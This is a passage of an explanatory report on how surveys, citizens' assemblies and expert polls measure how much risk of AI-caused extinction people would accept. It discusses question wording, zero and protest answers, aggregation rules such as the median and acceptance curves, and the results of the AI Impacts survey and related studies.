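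Karger gives a similar example from an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan said she was optimistic about AI, but when the interviewer asked whether that meant a zero chance of extinction, she answered "Not zero" and suggested perhaps 15%. Some people would call a 15% chance of extinction an emergency. Pollsters who ask whether a risk is "low enough" or "acceptable" leave each respondent to decide what those words mean.

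Explaining the scale may help a little. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the researchers told respondents that 0% means an event will certainly never occur, 50% means it is as likely as not and 100% means it is certain. That should discourage people from using 50% to say "I don't know" and 0% to say "hardly ever". The explanation doesn't help them distinguish 0.1% from 0.0001%.

### Opinions before and after a talk

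A better questionnaire can measure firm opinions more accurately, but if people make up an answer on the spot, there may be nothing stable to measure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before opening the discussion to the audience. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the same survey before and after.

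Respondents gave the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%. But respondents had to choose one of seven bands, and the median moved only because it crossed from the 40–60% band into the next. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (61%) stayed in the same band, while 29 people moved up and six moved down.

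People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most. Of the 15 who had heard "a little" about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept their estimates and two lowered them. Before the talk, the novices' estimates had not differed much from anyone else's, so a survey taken then would not have shown how easily they would change.

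Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group. The second survey came straight after the event, when people may have wanted to please him or may not yet have had time for doubts. People who choose to attend a talk about human extinction are also unusual. The study can't show that the changes lasted or that they were improvements, but it is reasonable evidence that newcomers' estimates can move by 10 points or more in an hour, even when most people's don't.

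The bands may also have affected the starting point. The lowest was "under 5%", which grouped people who thought extinction impossible with people who gave it a 1 in 25 chance. Five of the seven bands lay above 20%, and the middle one was 40–60%. Someone with no idea what to say might have chosen a band near the middle.

### From estimates of risk to limits on risk

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how much risk people expect, or ordinary hazards such as insecticide. No published experiment appears to have varied the number format in a question about how much risk of an AI catastrophe people would accept. Whether a finding also applies to the risk people would accept depends on what causes the effect.

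The effects of formats, examples and scales should carry over from estimates of risk to limits on it, because they arise when people turn a vague sense of "very small" into a number, and both tasks require that. The effects on limits could be larger, because many people have heard estimates of AI risk in the news and can repeat one, but hardly anyone has heard a figure for how much risk is acceptable.

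Zero-risk bias should carry over too, since the parents and officials in those studies were choosing how much safety to buy, which is closer to stating a tolerance than making a forecast. Schubert and colleagues studied how bad people think extinction is, so their findings apply directly to the harm side of any trade-off. The Harvard result is the least certain to transfer, because an argument that AI is dangerous gives people a reason to raise their risk estimates but no obvious reason to change how much risk they would accept. Tolerance might be more stable than those estimates if it reflects people's values, or less stable if they have never thought about it.

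Risk tolerance is also harder to study than forecasts. Researchers can find the best format for forecasts by testing people on risks with known answers, such as deaths from lightning, and Karger's colleagues have begun to do this. But there is no known answer for how much risk a person should accept. The best available test is whether someone gives roughly the same limit in different formats and sticks to it after seeing what it implies.

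Researchers can at least ask for expected risk and acceptable risk in the same format. Suppose someone answering in percentages expects a 2% risk and would accept 0.1%. In a 1-in-X format with examples, she might answer 1 in 30 million and 1 in 600 million. Both numbers are far lower, but in either format the risk she expects is 20 times the risk she would accept. If the researcher instead compared her expected risk in percentages with her acceptable risk in 1-in-X form, it would seem 12 million times too high. The aviation comparison has this weakness because it compares experts' percentage forecasts with a limit the researcher calculated from accident statistics.

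### When people answer zero

Any of these distortions could produce a zero answer, meaning that no probability of catastrophe is acceptable whatever the benefit. A coarse scale turns small limits into zeros, and people who can't feel the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million may reject both just because a catastrophe is possible.

In the insecticide study, researchers also offered parents a cheaper product with slightly higher risks, 16 poisonings per 10,000 bottles instead of 15. More than two thirds said they wouldn't buy it at any price. Yet they were willing to use a product that already caused 15, so they can't have thought that every risk to a child was unacceptable. With a large enough discount, they could also have spent the savings on making their children safer in other ways. They refused to accept an increase in risk in exchange for money. AI would also add a risk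 of catastrophe in exchange for a gain, so many people would probably react to it in the same way, even though they already live with some risk of extinction from nuclear war.

But someone who understands the numbers can also answer zero deliberately, because they think it's wrong to gamble with other people's lives when the dead can't be compensated, however good the odds were.

Someone who would privately accept a 1 in a million risk of AI catastrophe might still answer "none" because zero is a sensible rule to support. If even the best safety case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, no company can show that its AI meets her limit, so she would have to reject every real proposal, just as she would with a limit of zero. She may also suspect that once governments allow a small risk, companies will push for a larger one.

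Asking about a one-in-a-billion risk does not reliably show whether someone rejects all AI risk on principle, because many respondents will have no sense of how small that is. A better question would ask about an AI that carries a 1 in a million risk of extinction but removes a 1 in 100 risk of extinction from a pandemic. Someone who objects to gambling with humanity for gain could still accept this AI, because it makes everyone safer. Someone who refuses it may doubt that it would remove the pandemic risk, or may think that causing a death is much worse than failing to prevent one. If neither is true, their insistence on zero AI risk looks like zero-risk bias, a preference for eliminating one risk completely even when accepting it would lower the total risk.

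No survey has yet measured how many zero answers fall into each group, so it would be a mistake to discard them as errors or to report them all as moral opposition to AI.

### One question, written badly and then well

A bad question about tolerance might look like this:

> What level of risk from AI is acceptable? Move the slider to show your answer. (0% to 100%, in steps of 1%, starting at 0%)

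The question doesn't specify the harm, the benefit, the alternative, the people at risk or the time period. The scale can't record a limit below 1%, and a respondent who skips the question appears to demand perfect safety.

A better version takes longer to read:

> Suppose companies could build an AI that would cure most cancers and give the average person 20 more years of healthy life. There is also a chance that it would kill everyone on Earth before 2100, including people who never used it. If nobody builds it, today's AI tools will remain available and medicine will keep improving at its present rate.
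>
> Imagine a million worlds exactly like ours, all of which build this AI. What is the largest number of those worlds in which everyone could die for you still to want our world to build it?
>
> - 100,000 worlds or more (10% or more)
> - 10,000 worlds (1%)
> - 1,000 worlds (0.1%)
> - 100 worlds (0.01%)
> - 10 worlds (0.001%)
> - 1 world (0.0001%)
> - Less than 1 in a million, but more than zero
> - None: I would not accept any chance of this, however small
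> - I would not want this AI even if it were completely safe
> - Not sure

Every answer option uses the same denominator, as *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends, and also gives a percentage. People who would accept only a very small risk can choose an answer other than zero, and people who don't want the benefits no longer appear to fear the danger. The steps are still coarse, since someone whose limit is 0.3% has to choose 0.1% or 1%, but the error is now a factor of about three rather than several thousand.

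The list will still influence people's answers, so half of the sample should see it in reverse order. A random half should also see familiar risks beside some of the answers, such as an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash next to 1%. Comparing the groups would show how much these familiar risks change the result, which the 2023 experiment couldn't do.

Finally, the researcher should show each person what their answer means and let them revise it. Someone who chose 100 worlds would learn that this is a 1 in 10,000 chance, about five times an American's risk of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and that it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. If they then change their answer to 1 world, the second answer is probably the better guide to what they would tolerate, and the researcher should publish both.

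## Turning many answers into one tolerance figure

People give many different answers even to a well-written question. To report that "the public accepts at most X", the researcher has to decide whose answers to include, weight them to match the population, and choose a rule for combining them. The choice of rule alone can change the figure more than a hundredfold.

Suppose ten people state the highest risk of extinction they would accept from an AI that cures most cancers and adds 20 years of healthy life:

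- Zero: two people
- 1 in a million: one person
- 1 in 100,000: one person
- 1 in 10,000 (0.01%): two people
- 0.1%: one person
- 1%: two people
- 10%: one person

### Mean, median and geometric mean

The ten limits add up to about 12.1%, so the mean is 1.2%. Nine of the ten people would refuse that risk. The other person's limit of 10% makes up more than four fifths of the total. The median is 0.01%, because the fifth- and sixth-lowest limits are both 0.01%. The mean is about 121 times the median.

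Respondents can also shift the mean by exaggerating. If the most tolerant person wanted the published figure to match her own limit of 10%, she could claim to accept 98%, which would raise the mean to 10% but leave the median at 0.01%.

The geometric mean, which multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root, limits the influence of a few large answers. But one zero makes the product zero, so if one person in a thousand answered zero, the public tolerance would be zero. Leaving out the two zeros here gives 0.042%. Replacing each of them with 1 in 10 million gives 0.008%, and replacing them with 1 in a trillion gives 0.0008%. The last two results differ tenfold only because the researcher assigned a different arbitrary number to people who had accepted no risk.

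Economists have good reason to use the mean when they ask what people would pay for something. The mean multiplied by the population gives the total value, and if that exceeds the cost, the winners could in principle compensate the losers. But *Democratic valuation (DV)* (2016) argues that the median level of spending people want on public services may be more useful to policymakers, since mean willingness to pay is hard to estimate and the median resembles the result of a referendum. The case for the median is stronger with extinction risk, because someone who would accept a 10% risk can't transfer that tolerance to someone who would accept none, and people who die can't be compensated.

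### The acceptance curve

An acceptance curve shows the share of people who would accept each level of risk. For these ten people, the curve starts at 100% at zero risk, because all of them want the AI if it is perfectly safe. It drops to 80% as soon as there is any risk, then falls in steps as the risk grows.

| Risk of extinction | Share who accept it | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
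|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 80% | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 80,000 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 800,000 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 8 million |
| 1% | 30% | 80 million |
| 10% | 10% | 800 million |

Under a majority rule, the tolerance figure is the highest risk that more than half of people accept, which is 0.01%. Under a two-thirds rule, it is 0.001%. Under a unanimity rule, it is zero, and it would almost always be zero in a real survey, because one person refusing any risk is enough, even if that person misread the question.

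In the Australian survey, at most half of respondents accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe for the benefits on offer, which gives one point on a real curve. Australians clearly reject a 1% risk under a two-thirds rule, but the result under a majority rule is too close to call because the margin of error is about three points either way. The mean tolerated risk is unknown, and even if exactly half accepted the 1% risk, it could be anywhere from 0.5% to about 50%. It would be 0.5% if that half would go no higher and everyone else would accept no risk, and about 50% if that half would accept any risk at all.

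The curve also depends on how researchers count people who don't want the AI even if it is safe. If two such people joined the ten and were counted as refusals, the share accepting a 0.01% risk would fall from 60% to 50%, no longer a majority. They should be counted if the question is whether to build the AI, since they would vote against it, but their answers don't show how much danger people will tolerate. A report could avoid most of these problems by publishing the whole curve, or at least two points on it, such as "60% would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk, and 40% would accept 1 in 1,000."

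### True zeros and protest answers

Economists have dealt with zero answers for decades in contingent valuation surveys, which ask people how much they would pay for things that have no market price, such as a wetland. Some people answer zero because the wetland is worth nothing to them or because they have no money to spare. Others value it but answer zero because they object to the question, perhaps thinking the government should pay. Economists call this second group's zeros protest answers, and usually identify them by asking people who answer zero why they did.

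In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, 353 of 645 people refused to give money to a fund for threatened birds. The researchers counted 264 of the refusals as true zeros, mostly from people who couldn't afford to donate or already gave to another cause. They classed people who would not donate to any such fund as protesters.

It is often unclear which answers count as protests. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked 1,335 meat-eaters in Germany, mostly from a university mailing list, how much extra they would pay for eggs and meat if farmers treated the animals better. The share counted as protesters was 8.7% if they had to both bid zero and give a protest reason, but 32.3% if the reason alone was enough, because many people objected to the question and still offered money. About a fifth of those who bid zero in protest said that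 animal welfare is a moral question that money can't regulate, and hardly any said that animal welfare didn't matter to them.

Researchers often delete protest answers because they think these hide the person's real valuation, but doing so can make the sample less representative. Frey and Pirscher cite a review of 157 studies in which protests averaged 18% of answers and reached 59%. *A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys* (Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff, 2010) combined ten surveys with about 22,000 respondents. The share of protesters ranged from 3% in a survey about the safety of chicken fillets to 56% in one about protecting the Wadden Sea coast from rising water. Older people, parents, people on low incomes and those who knew little about the subject were more likely to protest. In the German survey, people who bid zero in protest were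 also poorer, but they were younger and had fewer children to look after. Researchers can't assume they know which groups they lose by deleting protest answers.

Deleting protest answers would do more harm in a survey about AI risk. A German shopper who refuses to put a price on a chick's life may care a great deal about chicks, so her zero is a poor measure of how much she values them. But someone who says that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives is stating her actual limit, which is zero, so deleting her answer removes one of the people most opposed to the gamble.

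If a researcher deleted both answers of zero from the ten, the two-thirds rule would give 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and unanimity would give 1 in a million instead of zero. In a large survey, deleting 18% of the sample as protesters could turn a minority into a majority. If 55% of the remaining people accepted a risk, only 45% of the full sample would have accepted it.

If people would accept a tiny risk but answer zero because they don't trust any company to prove that it is tiny, their answers are closer to what economists call protests. Such answers could be common in Australia, where only 23% of people trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, according to Noetel. A follow-up question could ask these people to suppose that an independent body they trust had confirmed the risk figure. The researcher can then use any limit they give, and should keep the zero if they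 still accept no risk.

Atkinson, Morse-Jones and colleagues (2012), in *'When to take "no" for an answer'?*, tested a similar idea by adding text to talk people out of their protests. The text significantly reduced protest zeros in surveys about tropical wildlife and about the risk of losing water supplies. This is reasonable when the text clears up a misunderstanding, but when someone refuses on moral grounds, it amounts to pressuring them to give a number despite their objection.

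*Modelling Zero Bids in Contingent Valuation Surveys* recommends asking everyone who bids zero for their reasons, then using a statistical model to correct for bias from protest bids. For AI, it would be better to ask all respondents for their reasons, since people who name a limit may also have objections, and to publish the curve both with and without the disputed zeros.

### Majority choice or consent?

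Everyone faces the same level of extinction risk, whatever limit they would have chosen, whereas people who disagree about how much to pay for a wetland can sometimes pay different amounts.

The case for majority choice is that it gives each person an equal say and no one a veto. If the ten people voted on a shared limit, and each chose whichever option was closer to their own, 0.01% would beat every alternative, because six would choose it over any higher limit and six over any lower one.

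Four of the ten would refuse a 0.01% risk, though, and they would die with everyone else if the gamble failed. Extinction is permanent, unlike the result of an ordinary vote, which the losers can try to reverse at the next election. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for changes that are hard to undo, and the same reasoning supports at least a two-thirds rule for AI.

Supporters of consent argue that a majority cannot accept a risk on behalf of people who refuse it. A surgeon, for example, may not operate on an unwilling patient even if most other people think the operation is a good idea. Applied strictly, this principle would let one person block AI development for eight billion people, including patients it might have cured. It would also rule out much of ordinary life, since drivers and factories impose small risks on people who never agreed to them. Consent is a better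 argument for keeping imposed risks very small than for eliminating them.

Majority choice also requires deciding which population's majority counts. Suppose 60% of people in a country of 300 million accept a 1% risk of extinction from building an AI, but only 30% of people elsewhere do. The country could hold a fair referendum and build the AI with the support of 31% of humanity. Even a well-run national survey therefore can't establish that a risk to the whole world is acceptable.

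Future people can't answer surveys. Researchers can ask respondents to decide on their behalf, but can't check whether respondents have done so well. It is also unclear what consent would mean for people who will never exist if a catastrophe happens.

Another option is to let experts set the limit after looking at the surveys. Many respondents can't tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million, whereas experts can compare a proposed limit with those for other hazards and turn it into pass-or-fail tests for AI systems. But knowing how likely a catastrophe is doesn't settle how much risk is worth taking for 20 more years of life. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests that members of the public say, after discussion, how much risk society should bear, and that specialists diagnose technical failures. That seems the most sensible arrangement, provided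 the experts can't quietly loosen the limit when an AI system fails to meet it.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Deliberative methods give people time to learn and argue before they give their views, whereas a survey records what they think in a few minutes. In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen or more people, chosen partly by lot, meet for several days, question experts and write recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a larger sample of people read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups and question experts, and the organisers measure their opinions before and after. DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on these methods, says more than 1,000 deliberative assemblies have taken place worldwide.

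Organisers ran several such exercises on AI in 2025 and 2026, but apparently never asked participants how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held over two weekends in November 2025. EPFL wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 completed a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend all four days, and 40 took part. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right, so the organisers used a weighted lottery to partly offset this.

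In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the assembly's 20 proposals sets a limit on catastrophic risk. The proposals include a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans and a levy on companies whose AI destroys jobs. The organisers let participants choose the issues, and the opening expert talk covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs and Swiss projects. In the closing questionnaire, participants reported a more favourable view of AI than before. This is weak evidence about their risk tolerance, because people can come to like today's AI tools more without becoming more willing to risk extinction.

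Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a deliberative poll from the same month, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but they were open to those too with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. People can't set such conditions when they answer a question about percentages. Six technology companies collaborated on the project, and according to Meta, one of the six, the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question is about whether a company should build a dangerous system at all.

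*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, another Stanford exercise, held in October 2025, has the best design for measuring risk tolerance. It brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. With a control group, researchers can tell whether opinions changed because of the discussion or something in the news that month, which Kestin and Soares could not tell from their Harvard audience.

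*Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (Peace Magazine, 2026) also gives no tolerance figure. It lists policies that the inquiry's members adopted by consensus after five weeks of meetings, and the first item on the list is the energy and water that data centres use.

Researchers could adapt the Stanford design by asking people for their limits before and after several days of discussion and publishing both acceptance curves. They would need a large sample. If 24 of 40 assembly members accepted a risk, the true share in the population could be from 45% to 75%, even if the members were a random sample. With 500 people and the same 60% acceptance rate, the range would be 56% to 64%. A small assembly is more useful for learning why people refuse a risk than for measuring how many do. At either size, the result shows what people think after days of briefings, and voters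 who weren't briefed may not accept it.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose an assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI companies and governments. They argue that companies and countries would rather slow down together than race, but each keeps racing because it doubts that the others will hold back. Outside inspectors could reassure them, but not if the companies hire the inspectors and set the risk limits themselves. The assembly could instead set limits that no competitor had chosen.

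It could also avoid the problem of one country's majority risking everyone else's lives. If a thousand members represented the world by population, about 180 would come from India and 40 from the United States. The group's limit might not be stricter than an American one, because in Jones's model poorer people should accept more risk in exchange for economic growth, and most of the members would be much poorer than the average American.

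## What AI researchers say about acceptable risk and the pace of development

Pollsters have questioned thousands of AI researchers about the technology's dangers, usually asking how likely a catastrophe is, how fast AI should advance, or whether its benefits outweigh its risks. No published survey appears to have asked them for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. The closest thing is an economic model by Growiec and Prettner, which calculates the maximum probability a hypothetical benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. Anyone who wants to know how much risk researchers would accept has to infer it from their answers to other questions.

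### The AI Impacts survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, emailed 20,066 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 1,600 emails bounced, and 15% of the remaining recipients (2,778 people) answered at least one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

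Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or time period they covered.

| Cause named in the question | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
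| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question. Those asked how likely humans are to lose control of AI and be wiped out or disempowered as a result gave a median twice as high as those asked about AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The groups are large, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

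These figures measure how much risk respondents expect. The survey came closer to measuring how much they would tolerate with a question about which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Of the respondents, 4.8% chose much slower progress, 29.9% somewhat slower, 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% somewhat faster and 15.6% much faster.

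Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress (38.4%) than slower (34.7%), and 65.3% chose the current speed or faster. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This makes the question clearer than SARA's question about a ten-year delay, where some Australians may have wondered whether rivals would keep going.

These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and was still describing the results as coming soon in October 2025, but they do not appear to have come out since. Axios noted in September 2026 that AI had made great leaps in a single year in its ability to act on its own, break into computer systems and speed up AI research. Researchers who were happy with the speed of development in 2023 may well want it to be slower than it is today.

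### Did the questions assume the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to take part in the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such a question could support alarming conclusions.

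That assumption doesn't explain the 5% median. It appears in a question about whether such machines would be good or bad for humanity in the long run, where the median respondent put 5% on "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction and 10% on "extremely good" ones. The three questions in the table refer only to future AI, and their medians are just as high or higher. (Respondents reached them later in the survey, though, and may still have had such machines in mind.)

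Dietterich's wider complaint, that most respondents probably didn't carry out a careful risk analysis, is harder to answer. The survey didn't ask them to justify their predictions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions about extinction didn't say how it would happen. But a more detailed question might not have produced lower estimates, since the version that named loss of control produced higher ones.

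When researchers can name any concern about AI, they seldom mention extinction. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk got 3.4%, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control and in line with human values.

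O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities hides the diversity of researchers' views, and they present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. But the two surveys are compatible, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and mass fraud is nearly certain can reasonably worry more about fraud. A low ranking also doesn't mean that people would accept the risk. Hardly any drivers would accept a 5% chance of brake failure, even though few would name it as their main worry about cars.

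### Who answered?

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, summarised its results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). One reader suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had ignored the invitation. Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered payment (typically $50) to attract people with no special interest in the topic. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

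Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey to warn about AI.

This makes a large bias towards worried people unlikely, but a fairly small one would be enough to move the median. When asked about long-run effects, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If only 48% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for everyone the survey reached would fall below 5%. Dietterich himself shows that some people don't take part because of their opinions. The finding that many AI researchers see a serious risk is much less vulnerable to this bias. Even if none of the nonrespondents would have said 5% or more, the respondents who did would make up almost 9% of everyone the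 survey reached.

The choice of conferences could also affect the results. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Pew Research Center drew more broadly when it compared American AI experts with the public, choosing its experts from 21 conferences whose subjects included ethics, policy and business. O'Donovan and colleagues report that Pew's 1,013 experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation.

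Grace accepts that question wording affects the answers, which is why the survey includes several versions of important questions. The effects can be large. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their combined forecast was 17 years. The other half gave the probability that it would exist by certain fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

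Researchers might also write 5% when they mean something tiny, as the college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey may have done. Grace doubts it, because someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% would naturally enter 0% or 1%. But the graduates' median was 2% before they saw examples of rare events and far lower afterwards, which weakens this argument. Grace also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about AI's effects give similar or somewhat higher numbers, even though they have presumably come across other small probabilities. This is better evidence, but some of them may have thought about the subject so much because they already considered the danger large.

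Grace is more cautious about what the 5% refers to. The question combines extinction with permanent loss of power, and Grace sees some signs that respondents put only a small part of their probability on extinction. Someone who gives 5% might therefore mean a 0.5% chance that everyone dies and a 4.5% chance that people live on without control of their future. A limit on the risk of either outcome wouldn't apply to the other.

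### When should anyone build AGI?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked respondents whether and how quickly we should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The options were to never build AGI, to build it eventually but not soon, to build it soon but not as fast as possible, or to develop more powerful and general systems as fast as possible. The AI Impacts question about speed did not let respondents say that some kinds of AI should never exist.

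Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Most of the AI safety researchers favoured building AGI eventually but not soon. People in industry were more divided. Field writes that "36" of them preferred rapid development, which almost certainly means 36%, since industry supplied only 16.3% of the sample. The percentages for the four professional groups (66.3% academic, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety and 8.1% other) fit a total of 86 people, which would mean that 14 worked in industry and eight in safety. In that case, five people in industry preferred rapid development.

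The groups are too small to show how AI engineers or safety researchers in general want to proceed. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through one fellowship programme in Cambridge, so they may already have held similar views on timing.

The survey is more useful for explaining why people disagree about timing. Respondents rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. On average, those who wanted AGI soon gave 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while those who never wanted AGI gave 1.8. Industry respondents also agreed more than safety researchers that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 versus 1.57). Much of the disagreement about timing therefore seems to be about how dangerous AGI would be. An engineer who wants AGI soon and a safety researcher who wants to wait might both refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe, if the engineer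 thinks the actual risk is one in a million.

A larger survey shows more clearly what people who work on these dangers full time think. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in general in 2023.

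That comparison reflects who attends such a summit more than how dangerous AI is, because people who put the risk at 0.1% seldom devote their careers to preventing it. Critics also complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of views, and had recommended memos arguing for some of the priorities that the survey then measured. One critic guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another objected that the results averaged the views of real leaders with those of much less influential people, and guessed that the summit had done only moderately well at inviting the strongest critics of the consensus. The organisers agreed that the group leaned towards concern, but replied that many attendees had probably finished the survey before reading the memos.

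The 59 respondents did not state the highest risk they would accept, but they did say which problems needed more resources. Their answers show that estimates of risk are only loosely related to preferences. Although their median risk estimate was 25%, they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI and strongly towards spending more on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Some may have thought that misaligned AI already received enough attention, and some may have expected most of the 25% to come from human misuse.

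### Risks against benefits

Another group of surveys asks researchers to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, without giving a probability for either. AAAI used the word "acceptable" in its survey of AI researchers for a report on the future of the field, which a panel of 24 researchers published in March 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). O'Donovan and colleagues quote the survey's finding that 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose the opposite.

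A researcher who would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe and one who would accept none could both belong to the 77%, because each would have a different idea of what is acceptable. Many may also have chosen for practical reasons. In the same survey, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Those who saw no promising route to AGI could have preferred to work on useful systems even if they did not think AGI would be dangerous.

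AI researchers are much more likely than the public to think that AI's benefits match or outweigh its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers held this view, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the shares were 57% and 28%.

People who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks can still be seriously concerned about those risks, as a study by Bao and colleagues shows. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the study surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, used a statistical method to group them by the risks and benefits they perceived, and compared them with the public.

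| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to be positive, but twice as many scientists were ambivalent as were positive. A question about acceptable risk would be most informative for the ambivalent group, because they think the risks and benefits are both large. Two ambivalent scientists could agree on every risk and benefit and still differ widely on how much risk is acceptable.

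### Do experts weigh risk differently?

The gap between experts and the public may exist because experts think the danger is smaller, or because they give the same danger less weight. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, collected data that can help separate these explanations. They surveyed 119 academic AI experts, about two thirds of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios, ranging from AI creating many jobs to AI destroying humanity, for risk to them personally, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

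They then estimated how each person's average ratings for risk and benefit predicted their overall rating:

- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Experts seem to give risk less weight relative to benefit than the public does. Benefit counted 3.2 times as much as risk for the experts (0.623 divided by 0.195) and 1.95 times as much for the public. If AI came to seem 10 points riskier, an expert would need to see about three points more benefit to keep the same overall opinion, while a member of the public would need about five. The experts' ratio is uncertain because there were only 119 of them. Allowing for sampling error in the weight on risk, it could be anywhere from about 2 to 8.

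But the difference in weights explains almost none of the gap in opinion. The experts gave AI an average value of −4.0, compared with −19.7 for the public. They rated its risk at 19.3 and its benefit at 15.3, while the public rated them at 34.7 and −5.2. Putting the public's risk and benefit ratings into the experts' formula gives a value of −20.1, almost exactly what the public gave. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's formula gives 0.2, slightly higher than the experts' actual average. The experts' lower starting point of −10.1 offsets the lighter weight they give to risk, so the average gap comes from how much risk and benefit each group sees.

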